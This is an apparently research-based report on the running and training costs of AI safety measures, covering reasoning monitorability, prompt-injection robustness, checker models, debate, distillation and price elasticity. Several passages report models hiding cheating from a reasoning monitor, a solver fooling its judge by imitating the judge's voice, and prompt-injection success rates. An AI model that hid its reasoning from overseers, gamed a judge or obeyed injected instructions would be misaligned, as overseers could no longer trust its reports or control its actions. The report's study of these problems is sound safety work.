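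OpenAI found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor. It also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a hundredfold, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. When two models scored equally on science, mathematics and programming tests, a smaller model that reasoned more tended to be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned less. A larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so more of its work can take place in its activations, where a text monitor cannot detect it.

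The smaller model usually needs more computing in total to reach the same ability, and OpenAI calls the extra computing a monitorability tax. A model a tenth the size can write about ten times as many tokens for the same computing. Suppose the large model needs 500 tokens for a task and the small one needs 8,000. The small model then does 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 times as much arithmetic. Even if it writes three times as fast, its user waits more than five times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison and noted that it may affect which model a company chooses.

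A developer can instead accept a loss of ability as the alignment tax. With the same extra computing, the developer would get more ability by letting the large model reason for longer than by switching to the small model. The small model would be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. If more reasoning can recover the lost ability, Leike's method from the discussion of alignment taxes could express the loss as a percentage of extra computing.

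OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the exchange rate may be different for work such as legal advice or customer service.

In March 2025 Baker and colleagues had used "monitorability tax" mainly for the benefit a developer gives up by not training a model on what it writes in its reasoning. They rewarded a model for reasoning that their monitor did not flag as cheating. With a little of this training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than before. With more, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative may therefore have to avoid training on it and accept a weaker model. They also mention more expensive inference as a possible form of the tax, so readers can't compare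 two figures for it without knowing whether each measures the benefit lost by skipping training or the cost of extra computing.

### How much reasoning can a developer cut?

Shorter reasoning is cheaper, which also gives developers a reason to do the opposite of what OpenAI recommends. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used three methods to train three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. The first cut off every answer at a fixed length. The second gave the model a target length in the prompt and penalised it for missing it. The third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

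They then had a monitor read the shortened reasoning. In some tests the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, and in others it contained a misleading remark about what most doctors would diagnose. The reasoning still disclosed these influences at about the same rate, even when it was much shorter. Monitorability fell only under very heavy compression. The fall depended on how much a model's reasoning had been shortened relative to its original length, so one model could write more than another and still be harder to monitor.

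Results were worse on a stricter measure, in which Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its reasoning. The reasoning became significantly less useful in 11 of 15 cases. Most of the loss arose because the trained models' answers had become less consistent, so no explanation could have made them predictable. In the best case, the reasoning was 65 percent shorter and slightly more useful than the original.

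If that result holds for larger models, a developer could cut more than half of the reasoning tokens without losing much oversight. But a model may need only one sentence to admit that a user's wishes affected its answer, whereas Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. Their test is weak evidence that a monitor could catch a hidden flaw in a long program from shortened reasoning, because the monitor may need to see every step.

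### Does more reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Text written for an overseer is useful only if someone reads it, so a company might instead pay for longer reasoning in the hope that the model will resist attacks by itself. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. For many types of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even without special training against those attacks, but there were important exceptions.

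Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models and varied the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. To shorten it, they cut the model off and asked for a final answer. To lengthen it, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. The benefit depended on the attack:

| Attack | Model | Share of attacks resisted at 100 tokens | At 16,000 tokens |
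|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: an instruction hidden in text that the model has to process | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Prompt extraction: a trick to make the model reveal a secret in its instructions | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful request: a direct request for dangerous or abusive help | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The 40-point gain against prompt injection took 160 times as many reasoning tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 5 minutes and 20 seconds for the reasoning instead of 2 seconds. Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped because their prompts told the model to ignore any instructions in the data, and a model that can reason longer is more likely to notice and apply that rule. Harmful requests are often ambiguous, and no such rule tells the model how to handle them.

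Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, offer a different explanation for the lack of improvement on harmful requests. They gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. A probe on the model's activations at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one refusal and one compliant answer picked at random, the probe correctly identified which was which 84 to 95 percent of the time. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The models wrote sentences that seemed to weigh the decision, but about three quarters of those came when the outcome was already fixed.

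Ri and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning switched off. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70 to 97 percent of prompts got the same result either way. Where reasoning did change the result, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three models complied more often with both, and the fourth refused both more often. On this evidence, a company that pays for reasoning to improve its refusals trades one kind of mistake for another, which it could do more cheaply by adjusting a filter's threshold. The models had at most about 20 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may use reasoning differently.

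Longer reasoning can also do harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses five sets of tasks to test whether models do worse as they reason for longer. The researchers had to design the tasks themselves because existing tests did not show the effect clearly, so the work is better evidence that the problem exists than that it is common. Exposed reasoning creates another danger. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained the attacker's instruction or the secret, even if the final answer did not. For one 14-billion-parameter model under prompt injection, the share of reasoning free of the attacker's instruction fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as the reasoning budget grew.

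They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a chance *p* of giving something away, then

chance of a leak in *L* tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance rises from about 1 percent after 100 tokens to about 80 percent after 16,000. Hiding the reasoning from users prevents much of this, but a model that calls tools while it reasons can do damage before it writes any answer. Customers also can't monitor hidden reasoning, so they have to rely on the provider.

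### Reasoning compared with filters

Anthropic's figures from commercial models allow a direct comparison with the cheap filters of the previous section. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the success rates of prompt injections with the model's thinking on and off, and with and without added safeguards. The attackers could refine their attacks over many attempts, so the rates are much higher than ordinary users would face.

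| Setting and model | No thinking | Thinking | Safeguards, no thinking | Safeguards and thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 4.11% | 2.09% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer, Opus 4.8 | 6.21% | 7.14% | 3.75% | 5.11% |
| Operating a computer, Sonnet 5 | 6.04% | 2.25% | 3.82% | 1.46% |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
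| Browsing, Opus 5 | 4.30% | 3.70% | 0% | 0% |

Thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half for Opus 4.8 in coding and for Sonnet 5 in computer use, but nearly doubled it for Opus 4.8 in browsing. For Opus 5, it changed little in any setting. The safeguards in coding and computer use were probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In browsing, the safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. For Opus 4.8 in coding, the probes alone did better than thinking alone, and in browsing the safeguards stopped almost all attacks whether or not the model was thinking. But for Sonnet 5 in computer use, thinking helped more than the probes did.

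*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computing helps more the closer an attack is to the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. This might explain why results differ so much between models, but Anthropic's table does not clearly support it. Opus 5 was already much more robust than Opus 4.8 and gained almost nothing from thinking, although it had little left to gain. The benefit of reasoning as a defence varies so much by model and task that a company would have to measure it for its own product. A company that already needs long reasoning to do the task well gets any protection it provides at no extra cost.

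### A second model that checks the work

In the opening example, a check added 57 percent to the cost of an answer. That figure assumes the checker approves every draft. If it rejects some, the model has to write them again. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *t* the share of right drafts that the checker approves, and *w* the share of wrong drafts that it approves by mistake. If *c* is the cost of a draft and *v* the cost of a check, then

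cost per approved answer = (*c* + *v*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

share of approved answers that are wrong = (1 − *a*)*w* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

Suppose 80 percent of drafts are right, and the checker approves 95 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Then 80 percent of all drafts pass, each approved answer costs 4.4 / 0.8 = 5.5 cents, and the overhead is 96 percent. The share of wrong answers falls from 20 to 5 percent. The company spends an extra 2.7 cents per answer to remove 15 errors per hundred answers, or 18 cents for each error removed.

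The same checker is much less useful on hard questions. If only 30 percent of drafts are right, an approved answer costs 10.4 cents, nearly four times the price of a single draft, and a third of the approved answers are still wrong. The user waits about half a minute on average.

These sums also assume that each new draft has an independent chance of being right. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra attempts work best when they differ from one another and something reliable can judge them. Otherwise more computing may only repeat the same mistakes. A model that never learned a fact will get it wrong in every draft, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

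Software companies already run such checks at scale. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that the company uses on nearly every pull request (a proposed change to a program). According to the product's guide, *Code Review*, several agents read the change at once, each looking for a different type of fault. Another step checks the suspected faults against what the code does, to remove false alarms. A person still decides whether to accept the change.

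*Code Review for Claude Code*, daily.dev's summary of the launch of Anthropic's code review system, puts the average review at $15 to $25 and 20 minutes. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent after the company began using the system. Of large pull requests, 84 percent received comments, with an average of 7.5 issues each, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. These figures probably overstate the system's benefit somewhat, because not every comment prevents a serious bug and engineers may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it.

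The percentage overhead of a review depends on what the change cost to write. A $20 review adds 20 percent if an agent spent $100 of computing on the change, and 400 percent if it spent $5. The review looks cheaper compared with the price of a person's time. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the review pays for itself by saving 9 to 15 minutes. Customers can also choose to run a review every time a developer updates a pull request, which Anthropic warns is the most expensive setting. Reviewing five updates at $20 each would cost $100. A manual mode lets a team reserve reviews for changes that are ready or that matter most.

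OpenAI has a similar system. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that code written by models has to be checked because nobody can assume the models are trustworthy, and that people can no longer keep up. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI and that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the project's whole repository than when it saw only the change.

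That improvement adds to the running cost. At $8 per million input tokens, reading a 2,000-token change costs 1.6 cents, while reading 200,000 tokens of surrounding code costs $1.60. OpenAI's reviewer and the model that writes the code are both versions of Codex, so the company doesn't have to build another model, but the two may overlook the same faults.

Checking every action would be too slow for an agent that takes hundreds of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how Codex reviews only some actions. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed area where it can do little damage, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary. Previously, users either approved these actions themselves or gave the agent full access. The sandbox acts as the first stage of a cascade. It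 is a fixed rule that takes almost no computing, and the reviewer runs only on the few actions it stops. If 2 percent of actions would cross the boundary and a review takes as much computing as an action, reviews add 2 percent to the total computing.

### Debate on every answer

In Hubinger's account of debate, developers need the opposing model only in training. A company could also hold a debate before each answer, and then the cost grows quickly because every speaker rereads what the others have said. Suppose *d* debaters each give one speech of *m* tokens in each of *R* rounds, and then a judge reads everything and writes a verdict of *v* tokens. The question is *q* tokens long. Then

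tokens written = *dRm* + *v*

tokens read = *dRq* + *d*²*mR*(*R* − 1) / 2 + (*q* + *dRm*)

The first reading term counts the question, which every debater reads in every round. The second counts the earlier speeches, and the part in brackets counts what the judge reads.

In a three-round debate between two debaters, with the question and answer lengths from the opening example (*q* = 1,000, *m* = 500, *v* = 100), the models write 3,100 tokens and read 16,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the writing costs 12.4 cents and the reading 12.8, for a total of 25.2 cents, nine times the 2.8 cents for a plain answer. If the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for text that a debater had already read, the total would fall to about 21 cents.

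A fair comparison gives a single model the same budget. For 25.2 cents, a company could have the model write nine drafts and pay a judge to read them all and choose one.

| Debaters and rounds | Cost | Multiple of a plain answer | Drafts and a judge for the same money | Wait for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 debaters, 1 round | 7.6 cents | 2.7 | 2 | 13 seconds |
| 2 debaters, 3 rounds | 25.2 cents | 9 | 9 | 34 seconds |
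| 4 debaters, 3 rounds | 58.8 cents | 21 | 23 | 34 seconds |
| 2 debaters, 6 rounds | 63.6 cents | 22.7 | 25 | 66 seconds |

Doubling either the debaters or the rounds more than doubles the cost, because the rereading grows faster than the writing. The waiting times assume, as before, half a second to read and 50 tokens a second to write. Debaters in the same round can write at the same time, but each round has to wait for the one before. The drafts can all run at the same time, so choosing among nine drafts takes about 13 seconds, compared with 34 for a debate that costs the same.

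A debate may be worth more than nine drafts if it fixes errors that more drafts would not. If 80 percent of drafts are right and their mistakes are unrelated, nine drafts will almost certainly include a right one, and the remaining errors come from a judge who picks the wrong draft. More drafts do not prevent those errors, but a debate might, because an opponent has a reason to point out a flaw the judge would miss. If the drafts are all wrong in the same way, assigning a debater to the other side may produce an answer that more drafts would not. But a debater who argues well for a wrong answer can mislead the judge, and then the company has paid nine times the price of one draft for a worse result.

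The simple checker is hard to beat. In the earlier calculation it brought errors down to 5 percent for 5.5 cents an answer. If a three-round debate brought them down to 2 percent, the company would pay another 19.7 cents per answer to avoid three more errors per hundred answers, or about $6.60 per error avoided. That would be worthwhile for Zellinger and Thomson's hospital, where an error might cost over $100, but not for their online shop.

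### Which measures make the user wait

Longer reasoning nearly always delays the answer, and more money can shorten the wait only down to the limit that Erdil calculated. The same is true of the rounds of a debate. Several drafts, or several reviewers looking for different faults, can run in parallel, which raises the cost but adds little to the wait, though the judge or the final verification step still has to come last. A monitor that reads the reasoning as fast as the model writes it delays the user only by the time it needs to reach a verdict.

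Some checks can wait until after the answer. OpenAI tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint or done "something sketchy", while its original reasoning was still in view. The new reasoning made the model easier to monitor, especially when it had reasoned little the first time. Asking several times helped more. The monitor gained less if it saw only the follow-up answers and not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. The provider pays for follow-ups only in the conversations it chooses to inspect. If they cost as much as the original answer and it inspected one conversation in twenty, they would add 5 percent to the cost of answering.

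A late check suits work that people can hold back or undo. A 20-minute code review delays merging a change into the main program, but the developer can do something else while waiting. In a chat, a late check such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner can only limit what happens after the user has read a harmful answer. An agent about to send an email or delete a database has to wait for approval, however long the reviewer takes.

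## Whether the running cost can be moved into training

The assistant's checker adds 1.6 cents to the cost of each answer. The developer could instead use the checker during training, reward the model for drafts that the checker approves, and release the model alone once nearly all its drafts pass. Each answer would then cost 2.8 cents, the same as the rival's. This is a form of distillation, which means training a cheap model to reproduce what a more expensive process does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for reasoning models, in which an expensive version explores and verifies, and a cheaper one learns from its best solutions and answers quickly.

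If distillation always preserved a design's safety, a high running cost would be temporary, and few designs would fail a test of running cost. Amplification and debate, two of the oldest proposals for overseeing very capable models, both depend on a similar assumption.

### How amplification ends in a single run

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train models on questions that no person can answer or judge alone. Their solution was to let a person put smaller questions to copies of the model in training. Four processes run at the same time:

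1. The person takes a hard question, asks the model a smaller question that would help, reads the reply and asks another. After a fixed number of these, the person writes a final answer.
2. A second model studies records of this work and learns to imitate the person's part in it, which is choosing the smaller questions and combining the replies.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and, with the main model's help, answers many more questions.
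4. The main model learns to give the same final answers directly, without the smaller questions.

At first the main model replies at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for the model to answer, and the model learns the answers to the harder questions too. For example, to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design, the person might begin by asking about one part at a time. After enough rounds, the model can answer the whole question itself.

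Each round adds one layer of consultation, so developers never have to run the whole tree of 364 people from the earlier example. A training question with three smaller questions takes one imitator and three replies from the model. The finished model answers in one run, and Christiano and colleagues say the breakdown into smaller questions is "discarded as an artifact of training". They expect the model to find its own method of reaching the answers, which may be nothing like the person's method.

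Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A simple program took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computing per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of solved puzzles for ordinary training. The experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

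### What the 10 percent goal requires

Twice the computing per question is an overhead of 100 percent, well above the AI Impacts thread's goal of about 10 percent. The thread expected a small overhead only if judging is cheap or rarely needed, which can be written as

training overhead = *a* × *s* × *j*

Here *a* is the share of the training budget that goes to the stage with judging, *s* is the share of attempts that the developer judges, and *j* is the computing for one judgement divided by the computing for training on one attempt. All three were about 1 in the 2018 experiments. If a judgement took five times as much computing as training on the attempt, and *a* stayed at 1, the developer could reach 10 percent by judging one attempt in fifty. If *s* and *j* stayed at 1, the developer could also reach 10 percent by using amplification only for the last tenth of the budget.

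Judging a minority of attempts makes sense if most of what the model has to learn doesn't require judgement. An agent learning to operate a computer spends much of its training finding out what the buttons do, and an automatic signal that takes little computing can teach it that. A model that gives legal advice has less to learn of this kind, so *s* would probably have to stay high. Christiano and colleagues also saved computing on long documents by having their model read each document once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

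### Debate used only in training

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two copies of a model each state an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system can stop as soon as the copies have stated their answers.

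"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who opens with a place that has a fatal flaw will lose, so training rewards the model for considering objections before it names a place. A strong Go player similarly chooses a first move with the rest of the game in mind. After release, a user needs only the opening answer. A robot likewise needs a debate for each action during training but none during use. Hubinger also relies on dropping the debate after training when he proposes to release the first debater alone.

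Irving and colleagues also proposed reducing the cost of human judges by training a model to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. The model would not have to be as capable as the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

For years nobody had shown that this works with a capable language model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried it at Google DeepMind on competition-level mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker, fixed model judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers then scored the solver's first answer, so the result applies to a model that runs alone.

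The solver's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7 percent with debate training and 72.6 percent with a judge but no critic. With an answer key in place of the judge, it reached 77.3 percent. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, but that is only about two percentage points. The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that imitated the judge's voice, and its accuracy fell, whereas debate kept it near the peak. Most real tasks have no answer key, so a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and stop training in time.

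Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. They tested only mathematics, where the judge can assess answers more reliably than it could on a question of policy or taste.

### Reasons to keep the debate running

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by contrast, "the debate protocol is still run" after release, without human feedback, and the system trusts the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw. Under this protocol, some very long tasks need only a fixed number of human judgements, while the work of an honest debater grows only a little faster than the length of the task. This moves the human labour into training, but the second model still has to run after release. If it uses as much computing to follow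 each step as the first model used on that step, the overhead is 100 percent.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* why training alone might not be enough. A model that was honest in training could become less honest when its tasks change, or it may have behaved well only because it was in training. Their sketch, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how a company could argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then delivers a paper.

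The debates therefore continue, covering every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the outcomes. The final paper has to survive several debates in a row before anyone uses it. By the earlier arithmetic, even a one-round debate costs 2.7 times as much as a plain answer, so the running cost would be large.

Retraining also corrects the model only after the damage is done. If one bad decision can do at most *ρ* of damage, and the developers retrain after every *k* decisions, the model can do up to *ρk* of damage before it is corrected. At $100 per decision and 1,000 decisions between retrainings, that is $100,000, which a company might accept. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings like this, where no single decision could be catastrophic. In other settings they would need a guarantee that the model is not merely pretending to be honest, which they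 do not have.

A company that has to keep some form of debate may be able to run a short one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates on programming and logic problems. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, and a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit. In the opening example, using one criticism would reduce the cost from 25.2 cents for three rounds to 8 cents (2.8 for the answer, 3.2 for a 500-token criticism and 2 for the verdict). But the criticism helped in only three of the five pairs of models they tried. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

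### Teaching a model the safety rules

Commercial developers already move part of the cost of safety into training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its first reasoning models. OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in a model's instructions, collected answers in which the model reasoned about them, and deleted the rules from the examples. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them. OpenAI then rewarded the model for answers that another model, which could see the rules, judged to be good.

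This removes the cost of reading the rules. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, reading 5,000 tokens of rules with every question would cost 4 cents, more than the 2.8 cents for the answer. The cost of reasoning remains, at 4 cents per 1,000 tokens. An earlier method, Constitutional AI, used written rules only to produce training labels and added no reasoning when the model ran. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain depends on reasoning at run time.

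Some later evidence suggests that plain refusals depend little on reasoning at run time. Ri and colleagues found that thinking rarely changed whether a model refused. To find where the decision forms, they also trained probes at 20 positions in the text that a model reads before it starts to write. Probes at most positions predicted the refusal poorly, but those at the last few predicted it well. The four models seem to settle most refusals as they finish reading the request. If so, a provider could shorten the reasoning without much effect on refusals. OpenAI has stopped routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models.

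*SafeRBench* (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, measuring both how dangerous their answers were and how often they refused. Reasoning made the mid-sized models safer, but it made the smallest model and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. Turning reasoning off to save money would therefore probably make a mid-sized model less safe and might make the largest one safer.

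### What gets lost on the way

Distillation can also weaken a model's safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that models that learned to reason by simple distillation became systematically less safe, whether they answered quickly or reasoned at length first. The training copied the ability to reason but included nothing to preserve refusals.

Training on reasoning about safety works better, but the results depend on which model wrote the reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained each model on safety reasoning that the model itself had written. The average rate of harmful responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 19.57 to 4.50 percent, and the model reasoned about as well as before. Methods that took the reasoning from a larger outside model gave uneven results and often made the smaller model worse at other tasks.

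*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied such outside teachers more closely, using 7 teachers and 6 students. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students learned to reason about the rules but kept some unsafe habits from before the training, and the internal activations behind their unsafe answers still resembled those of the original model. However, the students did not always follow these habits. When a student gave an unsafe answer and the researchers sampled eight answers to the same request, most of the eight were safe in a significant share of cases.

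Pathmanathan and Huang used this to repair the student at run time. The student writes eight answers, and the system keeps the one whose activations differ most from the original model's. This cut the success rate of three sets of attacks by 28 to 35 percent on average, but the student's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8 and 11 percent. In the opening example, eight answers cost 16.8 cents, six times the price of one, and the original model must still read them for the comparison. Similarly, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains a model to judge the safety of its own answers and then has it choose the best of eight. Both methods start with safety training but still add a running cost to every answer.

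### What training cannot replace

A model can learn only from the cases its developers thought to include. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions for amplification have to cover everything the developers care about, and every subquestion that comes up along the way. Attackers look for requests outside those cases, so a provider still needs filters that it can change without retraining the model, although these can add as little as 1 percent to the running cost.

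Distillation into short answers also removes the text that overseers read. A model may learn to answer as accurately in 50 tokens as in 5,000, but the shorter output contains less evidence of how it reached the answer. OpenAI's finding that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor is consistent with this. Developers who want that evidence have to keep paying for the longer reasoning, at least in the conversations they intend to inspect.

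Training against a checker can also make the checker unreliable. In the Google DeepMind experiment without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less as training went on, because the solver had learned what the judge would accept. If a company trained a model this way and used the same judge to check its answers after release, the judge would approve many wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats the exploitation of judges as an unsolved problem even for debate training, and proposes using several judges.

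The simplest precaution is to keep one checker out of training, so that the model can't learn that checker's weaknesses. Running it on every answer brings back the 57 percent overhead, while running it on one answer in twenty adds about 3 percent. At that rate it would stop few bad answers, but the developer could estimate how often the model gives them. A model that judges its own answers, as in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, can't replace this checker, because any mistaken belief that makes an answer wrong can make the judgement wrong too.

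### When the training bill is too large

A design that passes a test of running cost by moving that cost into training may then fail Hubinger's test of training competitiveness. Suppose that distilling the checker's judgement would double the cost of training, as amplification did in the 2018 puzzles, and remove a running overhead of 57 percent. Distillation is then cheaper only if the developer spends more than 1 / 0.57, or about 1.75 times, as much on serving the model as on training it.

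| Serving cost divided by training cost | Total overhead with the checker | Total overhead with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025) | 23% | 60% |
| 1.75 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 43% | 25% |

If distillation met the 10 percent goal, the threshold would fall from 1.75 to about 0.18, and distillation would be cheaper for every company in the earlier spending table except Z.ai. The case for moving the cost into training therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can meet that goal with a large model. A developer also has to repeat the distillation for each new model, while a separate checker may serve several. But if safety is part of the model, a provider can't switch it off when chips are short.

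Training time matters as well as money. Debate training reached its peak more slowly than training with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, by three quarters, and only about half of each batch of examples taught the model to solve problems. They also warn that using separate models for the solver and the critic would double the memory needed. If debate stretched a one-month training stage to three months, a developer with a two-month lead would have lost it by release, however cheap the model was to run.

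## How price and waiting time affect which AI people use

If a developer can't move a safety measure into training, users face a higher price, a longer wait or both. In his post on the three alignment taxes, Jan Leike thought that a company whose model was 10 percent more expensive could lose many customers. Since 2025, economists have had enough sales data to test that claim, at least for customers who pay by the token. Most ChatGPT users don't pay by the token, and the evidence about them concerns waiting time.

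### Measuring the response to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use for each one percent change in price. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, then

use after / use before = (new price / old price)<sup>−*e*</sup>

With *e* = 1.1, a 10 percent price rise leaves 1.1<sup>−1.1</sup> = 0.90 of the old use, a loss of about 10 percent.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one account. Their main problem was that better models cost more and also attract more customers, so a simple comparison makes buyers look indifferent to price. They got around it with open models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often sell the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues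 related each company's daily sales of a model to its price, its speed and the length of text it accepts, and made the comparison stricter in steps:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on that date, and each company's usual sales of it | 1.11 |

The estimate doubles when the comparison is limited to a single model. In the strictest version, the evidence comes from cases such as one seller of a Llama model cutting its price while the others keep theirs. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.5.

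This is close to what a company like Fireworks would face if it added a filter to a model that its rivals sell without one. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if every seller had to add the filter. Customers could then avoid the higher price only by using less AI, and Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be much smaller.

An elasticity near 1 is surprisingly low for companies that sell the same model, since nearly all buyers of an identical product should go to the cheapest seller. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to six open models through competing companies and found that the products are not identical. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model got between 40 and 75 percent of mathematics problems right, depending on which of 11 companies ran it. Companies compress models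 to different degrees and set different time limits. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest seller's answers were clearly worse than the best seller's. A buyer who has found a reliable seller therefore has a reason to ignore a small saving elsewhere.

Some of the measured response to price comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from human decisions, because customers can let the software choose the seller and it takes price into account. The estimates also cover only day-to-day changes, but a firm may need months to decide whether to use AI for a task or to rebuild a product around a cheaper model.

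### Why open and closed models are a poor comparison

A much larger price gap separates open models from closed ones, which only their developers and chosen partners can run. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models had only about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45 percent in August and 25 percent again in December. If buyers cared only about price and benchmark scores, an elasticity of 1.1 would imply that a model at a tenth of the price would sell more than twelve times as many tokens.

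In *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) put open models' share at about a third in late 2025 and thought it had settled near 30 percent. The investor Tunguz (2025) summed up the OpenRouter findings as "weak price elasticity" and said closed models were keeping the work that matters most to their customers.

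The 2025 shares don't show that price hardly matters, because open and closed models may differ in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may overlook real differences in ability, or that customers may distrust open models because of privacy, reputation or weak support. Either would lead a buyer to pay more for a closed model while still caring about price.

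The settled share did not last. Tunguz's later figures show that open models produced 69.1 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter could classify as coming from open or closed models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models alone passed half of all use by June 2026. Open models were already far cheaper in 2025, so the price gap alone can't explain why their share rose when it did. Tunguz links the surges in demand to new releases, which suggests that many developers were waiting for a cheap model that was good enough. A safe but expensive assistant could be in the same position as the closed models of 2025, keeping its customers only until a cheaper rival catches up in quality.

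OpenRouter's customers probably switch models faster than most, since many are young companies that build apps and the marketplace exists to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers are likely to include more established firms. In mid-2025, about half of the Azure customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one model.

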